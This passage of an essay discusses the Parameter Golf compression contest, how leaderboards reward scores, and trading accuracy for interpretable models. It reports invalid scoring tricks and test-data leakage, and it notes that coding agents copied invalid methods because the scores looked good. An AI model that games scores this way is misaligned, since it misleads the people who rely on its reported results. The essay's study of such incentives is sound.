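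The lower score also did not bring much general ability. A participant's blog post, also called *Parameter Golf*, shows text from the baseline and from a near-record model. The near-record model wrote more coherently, but neither model could calculate 15 × 13.

### Incentives to choose a higher score

Parameter Golf also showed how strongly a leaderboard rewards scores, even wrong ones. Some entrants claimed scores below 1.0 by combining the network with a text-compression method that predicts individual bytes. They gave each of a token's n bytes the probability p^(1/n), where p is the token's probability. This can make the probabilities of the possible next bytes add up to more than 1. For example, if four two-byte tokens start with different bytes and each has a probability of 0.25, each first byte gets 0.5, for a total of 2. According to the blog post, the method brought no gain when the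 probabilities were calculated correctly.

Other entries used a data script that put 40,000 of the 50,000 test documents into the training data by default. Most of the affected participants had copied the script without noticing this. OpenAI reports that coding agents sometimes copied invalid methods from one another because the scores looked good.

Participants also disputed the final record. The organisers counted entries whose code was public before the deadline, even if the results came later (cocohearts, 2026, *Update leaderboard with May 1 audited rows*). Codemath3000 had filed six variants just before the cutoff, then closed five after testing. Another participant objected that this was choosing a winner after seeing the results. Codemath3000 replied that the variants tested only two known changes on two existing designs. The winning variant beat the previous record by 0.0011, a difference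 that would hardly matter to anyone using the model.

Leaderboards outside such contests create similar incentives. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) describes leaderboards that rank language models on tasks such as translation and question answering, on safety, or by users' votes between two anonymous answers. Because these rankings are based only on answers, a developer who accepts a lower score for a more readable model drops in rank. Users can see a worse answer immediately, but most can't check whether a model is easier to inspect. The benefits of inspection, such as finding a dangerous fault early, may also go largely to people who never pay the developer. A developer who makes this trade alone could therefore lose users to a competitor and get little in return.

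Smaller models are cheaper to serve, since a model with fewer active parameters needs less computation for each token. Paudel and Sheshappanavar also mention phones and other devices with little memory, and people who want to run a model privately on their own computer. But these users save money by rounding weights, sharing keys and values between heads, or using only a few experts at a time, and none of these methods necessarily makes a model easier to understand. Weight-sparse training does seem to make models easier to understand, but it also makes them more expensive to serve.

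Parameter Golf was partly a way to find people to hire. The Decoder's *OpenAI turns model compression into a talent hunt* reports that OpenAI offered a million dollars in computing credits and planned to interview some of the best participants for jobs. A program can calculate scores to sort thousands of entries, but experts would need a long time to judge whether each network makes sense. The organisers already couldn't inspect every submission by hand.

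### Small models for narrow uses

Giving up some accuracy for readability is easiest to justify when a model does one narrow task and its mistakes have serious consequences. *Theorem-Grounded Execution Ontologies for Interpretable Machine Reasoning* (2026) trades some benchmark accuracy for reasoning that people can audit, and suggests that the same tradeoff may suit high-stakes fields.

A readable model that makes more mistakes than an opaque one can still be the better choice if people catch enough of them. Suppose an opaque model is wrong in 2% of cases and a readable one in 3%. If reviewers can follow the readable model's reasons and catch half of its mistakes, the error rate falls to 1.5%. If nobody can catch the opaque model's mistakes, the readable model is the better choice only if reviewers catch more than a third of its mistakes and avoid overruling correct answers.

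People can be wrong to feel confident that they understand a model, as they were in Colin and colleagues' tests. A hospital or bank should therefore measure how many errors its reviewers catch, rather than assume that a small model will help them catch more. If the task uses structured data, it should also check whether it has to give up any accuracy, because Rudin's simple models were often as accurate as complicated ones.

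### Studying capable models directly

Small models are less useful for learning how the most capable models work. Existing tests of interpretability methods mostly use simple or artificial tasks, according to *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026). For example, InterpBench tests whether a method can recover an algorithm that researchers built into a partly artificial transformer, and MIB tests whether methods can locate circuits for controlled tasks such as arithmetic. The challenge proposes studying frontier models instead, to find out whether models that solve hard reasoning problems do so robustly.

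Small models may also lack a mechanism that larger ones have, as the smaller Chinchilla models seem to have lacked the one for choosing a letter. And a fault in a large model matters to the people who rely on it, even if a smaller model doesn't share it.

Researchers can check explanations of InterpBench's artificial models against the algorithms built into them. With a frontier model, there may be no built-in algorithm to check a convincing but wrong explanation against. Researchers can partly make up for this by testing an explanation's predictions, as Gao and colleagues did with their bracket-counting circuit. The same kind of test would work on a much larger network.

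### Scoring readability beside capability

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes that researchers should use interpretability as well as behavioural benchmarks to evaluate models. By its standards, a method's explanations should be falsifiable, reproducible by other researchers, and able to predict what the model will do. None of the four kinds of method it considers clearly meets all three standards.

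| Method | Can be proved wrong | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which base their answers on named concepts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Reading attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probing, which trains a simple model to read a property from activations | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings apply to methods, not to trained networks, so they don't yet show which of two models is more readable. A contest could turn them into a score for models, for example by setting a required BPB and having each participant submit an explanation with the network. Independent testers would use the explanation to predict the network's output on new text, including after ablating parts of the network. Organizers would then rank the entries that met the required BPB by the accuracy of those predictions and the length of the explanation.

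The two measures would need to stay separate, because in a combined score a large gain in BPB could hide an explanation that predicted nothing. The rules would also have to cover everything that affects the output. Otherwise participants could submit a simple network with a clear explanation and leave the difficult work to further training during the test, as Parameter Golf's participants did to work within the file limit.
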